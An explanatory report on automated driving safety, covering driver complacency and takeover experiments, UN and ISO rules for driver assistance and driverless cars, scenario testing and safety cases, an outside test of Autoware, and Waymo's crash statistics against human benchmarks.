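Louw and colleagues (2016) tested whether drivers who had lost track of what was happening on the road would recover if they looked at it again. Seventy-five people used a simulated Level 2 system under one of five conditions. Some had a clear view, others had light or heavy fog across the screen, and some also had an extra task. When the drivers then had to attend to a developing event, the groups at first looked in different places, but the differences disappeared within a second. The groups did not differ in how often they crashed, though with about 15 drivers in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Drivers who crashed in the first critical event had an erratic pattern of gaze, so looking at the road again had not been enough for them to recover.

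*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three experiments in which 106 drivers in real cars on a test track supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. The lead car then moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object, even though the experimenters had explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise, and the car had issued reminders to pay attention.

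Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement depends on understanding the need to act, and that having eyes on the road and hands on the wheel does not guarantee that a driver is engaged. A further analysis of the 76 drivers supports this. Those who crashed had generally been slower at every stage, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the system. They apparently saw the obstacle and assumed that the car would deal with it.

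A milder form of the same delay appears in city driving. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, put 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove four times, twice manually and twice with a hands-free system that kept the car in its lane and to 30 mph. The experimenters told them the system could not detect hazards. The hazards were a pedestrian stepping out from the left, a pedestrian stepping out from the right, and an oncoming car turning across the road.

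Drivers first looked at these hazards equally early whether they were driving manually or supervising the system, but they acted later when supervising. For the pedestrian from the left, they braked or steered on average 0.6 seconds before the hazard fully developed when driving manually, and 0.4 seconds after that point when supervising. Across the three events, the delay ranged from about 0.6 to just over 1 second. A car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres in one second.

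Part of the delay may be deliberate. When a pedestrian nears the kerb, a manual driver can just ease off the accelerator, whereas a supervising driver has to switch the system off. When the pedestrian then stopped at the kerb, supervising drivers were less likely than manual drivers to have reacted. But these supervising drivers knew that the car would not stop for anyone, and they met an event about once a minute. A driver whose car normally stops for pedestrians has much more reason to wait.

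### Complacency over repeated drives

Automation complacency builds up over many drives, because each time a driver looks away and nothing happens, she learns that looking away is safe. The tiredness that Mackworth studied, by contrast, sets in during a single watch, and a break relieves it. Most experiments last a single session, so they can't measure how complacency builds up.

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, followed 45 people through five simulated commutes of 25 minutes each, a day or two apart. The car drove hands-free at Level 2, and cameras checked where the driver was looking. The experimenters put a tablet with quizzes and videos within reach and asked participants to make the journey comfortable. Near the end of the fifth drive, the system failed without warning. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h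 sign and kept going towards a construction barrier, leaving drivers almost six seconds to react at 30 km/h.

The system had worked perfectly until then for 22 of the participants. The other 23 had reached five system limits in every drive, each with a takeover request four seconds before the system switched off.

| Response to the silent failure | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
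|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Three crashes after about two hours of experience is a poor result, because an attentive driver could easily have avoided this barrier. The camera system did keep people's eyes on the road. Drivers in both groups looked away about 20% of the time, and this share hardly changed from drive to drive. But among drivers who had met no limits, individual glances away from the road seemed to grow longer over the first four drives. Nkusi and colleagues did not test this trend statistically.

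Drivers who had experienced announced limits also reacted faster to the silent failure, and Nkusi and colleagues recommend that cars warn of possible limits too often rather than too seldom. The evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the two groups took part in different months, without random assignment, and the second group already trusted the system less before its first drive. There were also too few crashes to compare the groups. Bainbridge advised against faking failures to keep operators alert, since that destroys trust, but she wanted operators to practise and automatic systems to "fail obviously". The recommendation fits her argument, because a genuine, announced handover gives drivers practice and makes the system's limit obvious.

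### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. People may respond more slowly in a simulator, or be more willing to see what the car will do, because a crash injures nobody. But participants also know they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen. Nkusi and colleagues suspect that this is why glances away became shorter again in the fifth drive, just before the failure. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute times or crash rates.

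Rare errors are harder to study. If a system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, a driver averaging 30 mph will encounter one about every 333 hours. No laboratory can keep a volunteer that long, so experimenters stage a failure after half an hour or two hours and hope that drivers respond as they would after a year of use. If complacency keeps growing over that year, the experiments will underestimate it.

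Field studies cover longer periods. Nkusi and colleagues describe four-week trials on motorway-type roads in which drivers became more likely over time to be distracted and to take their hands off the wheel. The cars had systems from 2017 and older methods of monitoring the driver. Researchers also cannot stage a dangerous failure in public traffic, so these trials can measure how often people stop watching but not how often they would miss an error. The main evidence on missed errors comes from actual crashes, such as the death of a pedestrian hit by a test car in Tempe, Arizona, and collisions involving Tesla's Autopilot.

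### Why better software may not make the pair safer

If a Level 2 system makes one dangerous error every M miles and its driver catches a share c of them, the average distance between uncaught errors is

M / (1 − c)

Suppose a system makes one error every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every million miles. The manufacturer then improves the software until it makes one error every 50,000 miles, but the driver grows complacent and catches 95%, so one error still gets through every million miles.

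The driver's catch rate barely seems to have changed, but the share she misses has risen from 1% to 5%, which cancels out the fivefold improvement in the software. With other invented figures, the pair can even become more dangerous for a time:

| Miles between software errors | Share caught by the driver | Miles between uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 1,000,000 |
| 50,000 | 95% | 1,000,000 |
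| 50,000 | 90% | 500,000 |
| 200,000 | 50% | 400,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 0% | 2,000,000 |

The last row shows that there is a limit to how much a driver's inattention can reduce safety. At worst she misses every error, so sufficiently reliable software makes the pair safer even if she has stopped watching altogether. The danger comes from software that is reliable enough for the driver to stop paying attention but still needs her to catch its errors.

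Nobody has measured catch rates across this range. In the test-track experiment, which gives one data point, 72% of drivers avoided the obstacle or at least did not crash while looking at it. If drivers caught only 72% of all dangerous errors, the software would have to make no more than one every 276,000 miles to keep uncaught errors to one per million miles. But the experimenters chose a hard case, and drivers may catch ordinary errors much more often.

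Developers will also find it difficult to notice if drivers start catching a smaller share of the system's errors. At one error every 50,000 miles, a fleet has to cover five million miles to produce a hundred errors. Drivers who catch 95% of them would miss about five, and drivers who catch 99% would miss about one. Chance alone could account for a difference that small, so a manufacturer may have improved its software several times before it learns whether drivers still catch as large a share of errors.

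### Monitoring, warnings and ten seconds' notice

Regulators have responded mainly by requiring the car to monitor the driver. Older Level 2 systems in countries that follow UN rules usually check for hands on the wheel, often by sensing small steering forces. This check is crude. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with users of Tesla's systems, one of whom sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or on a call. The car beeped and then, in the driver's words, "it'll kick you out". Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Locking drivers out penalises inattention, but it also makes them take over when they may not have been watching the road.

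Newer Level 2 systems come under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which calls them driver control assistance systems. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that her eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a driver who seems disengaged and stop if she still does not respond. The regulation also discourages misleading names in advertising.

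The car in the Munich experiment had such a system. It warned the driver if she looked away from the road for more than five seconds, the limit in Regulation 171, or if her glances away added up to ten seconds within any half-minute, a limit from Euro NCAP, a consumer crash-testing programme. With only the first limit, a driver could look away for nearly five seconds, glance back for a fraction of a second and look away again without triggering a warning. If the driver ignored the first warnings, the car warned her more often, then told her to take control, and finally announced that the system was shutting down.

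This is a reasonable defence against phone use and sleep, but it does much less to help drivers like those on the test track who stared at the obstacle and hit it. The regulation's introduction states that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement" and that drivers are likely to supervise less as a system improves.

Level 3 needs a different rule because the driver is allowed to be doing something else. The taxonomy requires a "timely" request to take over but doesn't specify a time. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, gives the driver ten seconds to respond while the system continues driving. In that time, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h, the original top speed, and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available. The system must handle emergencies such as a stationary vehicle in the lane, so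 the ten seconds are for foreseeable changes such as the end of the motorway.

The experiments give moderate support to the ten-second figure. Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier reviews. One, covering 11 studies, found that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. The other, covering 17 studies, concluded that ten seconds was adequate. Both rest largely on averages, and neither shows how many drivers would need more than ten seconds. Officials in Britain's transport department have expressed concern about the ten-second rule. If a driver does not respond, safety depends on how well the car can stop by itself.

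### The dispute over hands-free driving

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed changes to Regulation 171 that give Level 2 systems more freedom. The European Transport Safety Council's statement *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that a car may now begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The driver's hands may be off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but must stay on it on other roads, including city streets. In both cases, the car checks that the driver is looking ahead.

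The council, a road-safety group, objects that the car does more of the driving while the human remains fully responsible. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls long monitoring followed by a split-second intervention "a recipe for disaster". The council also argues that a camera can't detect whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Norway's representative on the working party welcomed the stronger rules on driver monitoring but warned that the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to the meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs. The working party sent the draft on for a vote in June 2026.

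Supporters can point out that these systems are coming to market anyway. Nkusi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 28% of new vehicles worldwide had Level 2 equipment in 2024. UNECE says the regulation fills a gap by setting minimum safety requirements, and lists comfort and a lighter workload among the benefits of driver assistance. Manufacturers must have their designs audited, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and monitor their systems in use. Nkusi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that hands-free systems may be as safe as hands-on ones if cameras monitor the driver's gaze.

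The evidence on whether drivers do better with their hands on the wheel is mixed. Holding the wheel did not help on the test track, but Lee and colleagues cite a recent study in which it helped drivers react faster to silent failures. A camera is probably a better check on attention than a steering sensor, which is a reason to add the camera but not to let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The council's objection has better experimental support than the claim that gaze monitoring is enough, because in Munich and on the test track some drivers failed despite the monitoring or while looking straight at the hazard. None of these experiments shows that hands-free cars crash more often in real traffic than cars without the system.

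Answering that question requires crash reports and records of how far people drive with each system on. The council complains that Europe has no central agency to collect reports of such crashes and investigate them, whereas American manufacturers must report them to the federal road-safety regulator. An earlier amendment to the regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gave national authorities guidance on sharing information about incidents and remedies. A proposal from April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would commit regulators to continuously reviewing the rules as data come in. The working party received another proposal that month, which would let cars drive at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without asking drivers to hold the wheel.

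## Tests and safety cases before release

Before releasing a driverless car, developers cannot drive it the hundreds of millions of miles needed to prove a low death rate. Instead, they list the dangerous situations the car could meet, test it in each one, and explain to regulators in writing why the results justify release. This scenario-based testing consists of many thousands of short tests, focused on the moments when a crash is most likely.

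### A child behind a parked car

Suppose a company plans a robotaxi service in a residential district, where a child might run into the road from behind a parked car. The engineers first define the operational design domain (ODD). They might limit it to streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, in daylight or at dusk, when the road is dry or wet but not in snow. They could also exclude the streets around schools at closing time. Fewer children would then run out in front of the car, but the car would need a dependable way to stay out of those streets.

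The engineers then list scenarios and describe each one using quantities they can vary. In the scenario with the child, these include the car's speed, the distance at which the child comes into view, the child's height and running speed, the light, and the grip of the road. The engineers take realistic ranges from recorded traffic and crash reports.

Speed and sight distance matter most. If the car is travelling at speed v, starts braking t seconds after the child comes into view and then slows at a constant rate a, the distance it needs to stop is

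v × t + v² / (2a)

The table uses half a second for t and 7 metres per second squared for a, which is hard braking on a dry road. It assumes that the child stays in the car's path.

| Car's speed | Child visible at 10 m | Child visible at 15 m | Child visible at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 40 km/h | Hits at 28 km/h | Stops in time | Stops in time |
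| 50 km/h | Hits at 44 km/h | Hits at 32 km/h | Hits at 11 km/h |

When the child appears 15 metres ahead, a car doing 40 km/h stops with about half a metre to spare. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 m/s², it would hit the child at 25 km/h. A test at a single speed and distance could give either result, depending on the road surface, so engineers look for the conditions at which the car just fails to stop in time and test most heavily near them.

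Varying eight quantities over ten values each gives 100 million combinations. At one second per run, one computer would take more than three years, and a thousand computers would take about 28 hours. Only simulation can cover that many cases. The simulator can feed the driving software artificial camera images, which tests whether it recognises the child. It can also supply the child's position directly, which is faster but tests only the decision to brake.

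Next, the engineers repeat a sample of the simulated runs on a track, with the real car and a child-sized dummy on a motorised platform. If the car stops where the simulator predicted, the simulator probably models braking on that surface accurately.

Safety drivers then take the cars onto public roads. Engineers can't stage the hazard there, but they can measure how often people emerge from behind parked vehicles, how early the car detects them and whether it slows down in advance. They add any situation they hadn't listed to the simulator.

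Finally, the engineers estimate and record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after this work. In an invented example, someone steps out from behind a parked vehicle once every 20,000 km, and in one case out of 500 the car has too little room to stop. That leaves one collision every 10 million km. If slowing to 30 km/h beside parked cars cuts those cases to one in 2,500, there is one collision every 50 million km. Managers must then decide whether to accept that risk, lower the speed further or take the street out of the ODD.

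### What the standards cover

Six standards cover different parts of this process. Developers follow them voluntarily unless a law or a contract requires them to.

| Standard | Subject | A question for the engineers about the child |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | What happens if the brake controller fails as the child runs out? |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | Could low sun stop a working camera system from recognising the child? |
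| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Did the training images include enough small, half-hidden children? |
| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based testing | Which combinations of speed and sight distance must the car handle? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of the whole automated driving system | Do sensing, planning, braking and fallback work safely together? |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | Does all the evidence support the claim that the car is safe enough around children? |

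Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur, and how easily the driver could keep control. The rating determines how rigorously they must design and test the parts involved. A fault that drivers can easily handle gets a lower rating, but a robotaxi has no driver to do this, so its developer can't lower the rating for that reason.

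ISO 21448 classifies situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers reduce the known hazards and then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, judged against a target that the developer sets and justifies. UL 4600 lists the topics a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment. Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate.

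Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that these standards focus on the vehicle's own functions and neglect how it behaves among other road users. This criticism fits ISO 26262 better than ISO 34502, whose scenarios already involve other traffic. But none of the six standards specifies how many scenarios are enough.

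### How a safety case works

The safety case links the test results to the claim that the car is safe. Some developers draw it as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which breaks each claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. The top claim might be that the robotaxi is acceptably safe in this district. A narrower claim might be that the car protects children who run out from behind parked cars, which depends on claims about detection, speed beside parked cars, braking, and what happens when a sensor fails.

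Laying out the argument this way helps expose gaps. If every track test used the same dummy in daylight, the developer has no track evidence about detection at dusk, however many tests the car passed. The developer can then run tests at dusk or remove dusk from the ODD. But a neat diagram can make a poor argument look complete, because every claim has some document beneath it, whether or not the document supports it.

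### The UN rules and the careful driver

In June 2026 the UN adopted two closely matching texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. They require a safety case and audited safety management, which means organised procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. Manufacturers must test by simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

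The tests, including simulations, must meet credibility criteria. In practice, a manufacturer has to show that its simulator's results match those of physical tests under the conditions it uses the simulator for. Gardner (2026), a lawyer writing for the British firm Shoosmiths, explains that no single test method is sufficient. After release, manufacturers must report safety incidents, and the vehicles must store data that investigators can use.

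An automated driving system (ADS) must be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but there is more than one way to define such a driver. Guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain its own method. The manufacturer could compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver or assess whether the ADS behaves as a careful driver would.

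These methods can give opposite results. Suppose the reference driver and the robotaxi are both travelling at 50 km/h when the child becomes visible 15 metres ahead. The reference driver takes one second to start braking and hits the child at 48 km/h. The robotaxi takes half a second and hits the child at 32 km/h, so it does better. But a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h beside the parked cars, and would then have stopped in just over 13 metres, before reaching the child. A manufacturer that assumes the reference driver goes as fast as the robotaxi leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) makes the related criticism that virtual testing methods concentrate too much on collisions and too little on driving skills.

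### Who the rules bind

As of October 2026, neither UN text directly binds any manufacturer. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, more than half of which took part in the June vote and supported it unanimously, The Straits Times reported. If it gets through the objection period, which runs to the end of January 2027, it takes effect on the day of its adoption, according to the United Nations notice. It will not apply in countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it yet. Among the rest, a manufacturer with approval in one country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks, although national permits to operate a driverless service are separate.

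Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The agreement does not provide for mutual recognition. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text into its own rules after a successful vote, and one that decides it cannot explains why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the public can comment on the proposed topics until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

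The European Union's regulation on approving automated driving systems, available on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It also sets criteria for assessing results from simulators.

China is preparing a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4. At the UN working party's January 2026 meeting, its representative said that the standard followed the UN draft but added more detailed provisions. In late June, China's industry ministry said it was speeding up the drafting, according to *Китай участва в разработването на първия глобален технически регламент*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The ministry also promised stronger requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse.

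The Chinese standard therefore looks likely to be more prescriptive than the UN text, which relies more on the manufacturer's argument that its system is safe. Detailed requirements are easier to check and make cars easier to compare, but manufacturers may design their systems to pass known tests. A safety case can cover the hazards of a particular service, but its value depends more on the skill of its assessors.

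Work on the UN texts continues. Delegates have prepared a guidance document for the forum's November 2026 session, and the group responsible for testing has listed evidence for safety cases among the subjects that need more work. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to tighten the definition of a driver who is ready to take over by requiring that the driver has already responded appropriately to the handover. Looking at the road may not be enough, since some test-track drivers watched an obstacle and still hit it.

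### How companies decide to release

Because neither the standards nor the UN rules fix an amount of evidence, companies have to decide for themselves when they have enough. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. They were testers, engineers, managers and a researcher who had worked in automated driving for two to twelve years. Seven came through the research team's own contacts, and none worked in the United States, where Waymo runs its robotaxis. The researchers relied on what the practitioners told them and did not inspect company records. The study is good evidence that certain practices exist, but not of how common they are.

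Nearly all the practitioners described testing first in simulation, then on real computer hardware, and then in whole vehicles, and returning to earlier stages when the software changed. One engineer explained that a driving model may behave differently after colleagues convert it to run on the car's smaller computer. Tests of the original model are then only indirect evidence about the software in the car.

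The companies decide whether to proceed using collision results, success rates, scenario coverage, certification tests and accumulated mileage. Two practitioners described a saturation criterion, under which a company proceeds once it has collected enough driving data and the car's behaviour still matches expectations. One of them worked with staggered releases, each with its own mileage target. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough, and two said time and resources could affect how much they tested.

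That last finding is worrying because a deadline has no bearing on whether a car is safe. A safety case should at least record which tests the company left out and why.

The practitioners had no general way to handle failures they could not reproduce, define "safe enough", or argue that software based on machine learning is safe. If the car hits the dummy once in 200 runs and engineers can't reproduce the collision, they can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. By the zero-failure formula, they would need about 600 runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below one in 200.

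### A driving test by outsiders

An independent tester can check a car without relying on scenarios that its developer chose. Liu and colleagues propose a two-part test that requires no knowledge of the car's software. The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, covers individual skills such as responding to a pedestrian or merging into a roundabout. They called this part the "Driver Licensing Test" in the 2025 version of their paper, also titled *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

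The testers rank the cases for each skill by difficulty. For example, to rank cases in which another vehicle cuts in, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the test car would have to brake in each. They leave out trivial cases and cases where a crash is unavoidable, and they sample the difficult ones most densely. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

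A car that passes every case earns a certificate for that skill at a stated level of confidence. That confidence level depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, Liu and colleagues use a probability of 1 that there is no hidden failure around a passed case. But they also describe modern driving software as a black box with unpredictable failures, which is a good reason to doubt the assumption.

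The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate by sending the car through simulated traffic. Dangerous events are rare in realistic traffic, so the simulator makes them more frequent and then adjusts the estimate to compensate. If a driver runs a red light at one real crossing in 10,000 and the simulator raises this to one in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate for the simulated traffic with far fewer runs. At each critical moment, the simulator changes the behaviour of only the most threatening vehicle. It chooses that vehicle using a model of human driving in place of the test car, so it may be slow to find failures that no human would make.

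The results come from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, who tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. It passed 6 of the 14 skills:

| Skill (selection) | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |
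| Oncoming vehicle entering the car's lane | 71% | Fail |
| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 56% | Fail |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% | Fail |
| Pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
| Vehicle cutting in | 0% | Pass |

In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware had an estimated one crash every 330 miles, compared with an average of one every 330,000 miles for human drivers in the area. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result doesn't measure the safety of robotaxis in service. It does show that the test can find serious weaknesses. The test also revealed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged into its path, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

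The test supplied Autoware with the exact positions of other road users, so its collisions with pedestrians did not come from a failure to detect them. Autoware might have done worse with real cameras. The simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the recorded rate of 3.00. The method includes adjusting the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics, so this agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it appears.

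The team also tried the competency test on a track with a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. The car passed all ten cases, five with a turning vehicle and five with a child dummy crossing the road. This shows that outsiders can run the test on a commercial car, but it is weak evidence of the car's reliability. If the five child cases had been a random sample, passing all five would rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence.

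### What the tests can miss

Nobody can prove that a list of scenarios is complete. A scenario such as a child on a skateboard holding on to the back of a van is missing until someone thinks of it or a car encounters it. Statisticians can estimate how much is missing with a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events recorded. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 50 kinds occurred only once, the next unusual event has about a one in 200 chance of being a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort events into kinds, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' study reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

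Simulation has a different weakness: an error in the simulator affects every run, so more runs won't reveal it. Suppose a child's dark coat reflects less laser light than the simulated coat, so the real car detects the child at 10 metres instead of 15. At 40 km/h, the simulated car always stops in time, but the real car would hit the child at 28 km/h. Track tests can reveal such an error if they happen to use a dark coat. The practitioners described shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour as especially difficult to simulate, and considered a simulator good enough only for particular purposes. For example, a simulator that is accurate for braking may be useless for testing cameras.

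The developer chooses the operational design domain (ODD), the scenarios, the simulator and usually the risk target, and then writes the safety case. The developer has a commercial interest in release, and even honest engineers who have spent years on a system may look harder for evidence that it works than for evidence that it doesn't.

Independent audit is the main safeguard against this bias. An auditor can check the company's procedures, choose new scenarios and ask for a repeat of the track tests. But auditors depend heavily on the developer's data and may know less about the system than the people who built it. Audits are harder for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan has pointed out in the UN talks that it is difficult to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident.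 A black-box test like the Michigan one avoids some of these difficulties because the tester only needs to observe what the car does, but it can cover far fewer situations than the developer's own test programme.

Monitoring cars in service can reveal missing scenarios and simulator errors, because real streets contain situations that engineers left out. The company can also use monitoring to check the numbers in its safety case. If people step out from behind parked vehicles once every 5,000 km instead of every 20,000 km, the residual risk is four times the recorded figure, and the company can lower the cars' speed before anyone is hurt.

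Regulators are looking for other warning signs that appear before crashes. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs reports tests of several such signs on recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The drivers recorded were human, so the measure may work less well for automated driving.

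Monitoring starts only after release, so the first sign of a fault may be an injury. It also relies largely on the car's own sensors. If the car fails to detect a child and narrowly misses her, its log may contain no record of her.

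## Crash records of working fleets

Once a driverless fleet is in service, counts of real crashes can replace some of the estimates in its safety case. Waymo has published the most. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver or safety driver in the vehicle. They drove them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

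| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 55 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 841 |

The first row is based on very few crashes. A 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, means that Waymo had three where the benchmark predicts 58. The injury row is based on about 180 crashes, and the reduction it shows has been stable for years. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, writing for Waymo, found an 85% reduction over the first 7.14 million miles, to October 2023.

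The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the regulator NHTSA under a standing order. Waymo counts a crash, regardless of fault, if something touched its car and the car was not legally parked. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo.

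The benchmark comes from police records and official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for its own fleet and for the benchmark. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a fleet's crash rate. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a benchmark based on crashes would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to human drivers'.

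Waymo assumes, from a federal study, that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without that correction, the injury benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Some of those probably go unreported too, so in this respect the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

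In March 2025, Waymo (2025) began adjusting its comparison with human drivers for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their city average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, because that is what human drivers would average if they drove in the same places. Waymo does this calculation over small squares of the map. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

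Waymo also gives 95% confidence intervals. Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from its own crashes, since the human benchmark is based on billions of miles. For three serious crashes against 58 expected, a standard calculation gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. That range accounts only for chance, so the true value could lie outside it if the 32% figure is wrong for San Francisco or the mileage estimates are off.

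### Where the comparison is weak

In San Francisco, Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) calculates 1.27 from police records for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise that to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars are busiest. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark, but would be only 64% below 1.9. In Phoenix, the two benchmarks agree almost exactly after the same correction. Waymo's weighting by district is better in principle, but it relies on estimates of how far people drive in each small area.

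Waymo's count of its own serious-injury crashes may be too low, because it selects them differently from those of human drivers. For human drivers, it counts every crash in which the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. For its own cars, it starts with the crashes that it reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal, and keeps only those that the police report confirms. A crash would drop out if Waymo reported it as moderate but the police rated it as serious. It would also drop out if the police report had not arrived, since Waymo marks those crashes as unknown. At least one crash seems to have dropped out at the second step. Teoh and colleagues found two driverless Waymo crashes reported as serious by the end of 2024, and two fatal ones followed in the next nine months, but Waymo counts only three in total. If three more crashes belonged in the count, the rate would be twice the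 published one, and the reduction would be 90%, which is still very large.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Actual driving is the relevant comparison for the number of people hurt, but the new UN rules demand the performance of a competent and careful driver. Waymo replies that the crash rate of attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they cover. It uses an attentive driver as a reference only when it reconstructs individual conflicts. Even if careful drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's would still be 64% lower than theirs.

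Both sides of the comparison leave out freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare, and it may not add many soon. It suspended all freeway driving in November 2026, after California barred it from freeways, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. The results therefore apply to surface streets in five places with almost no snow.

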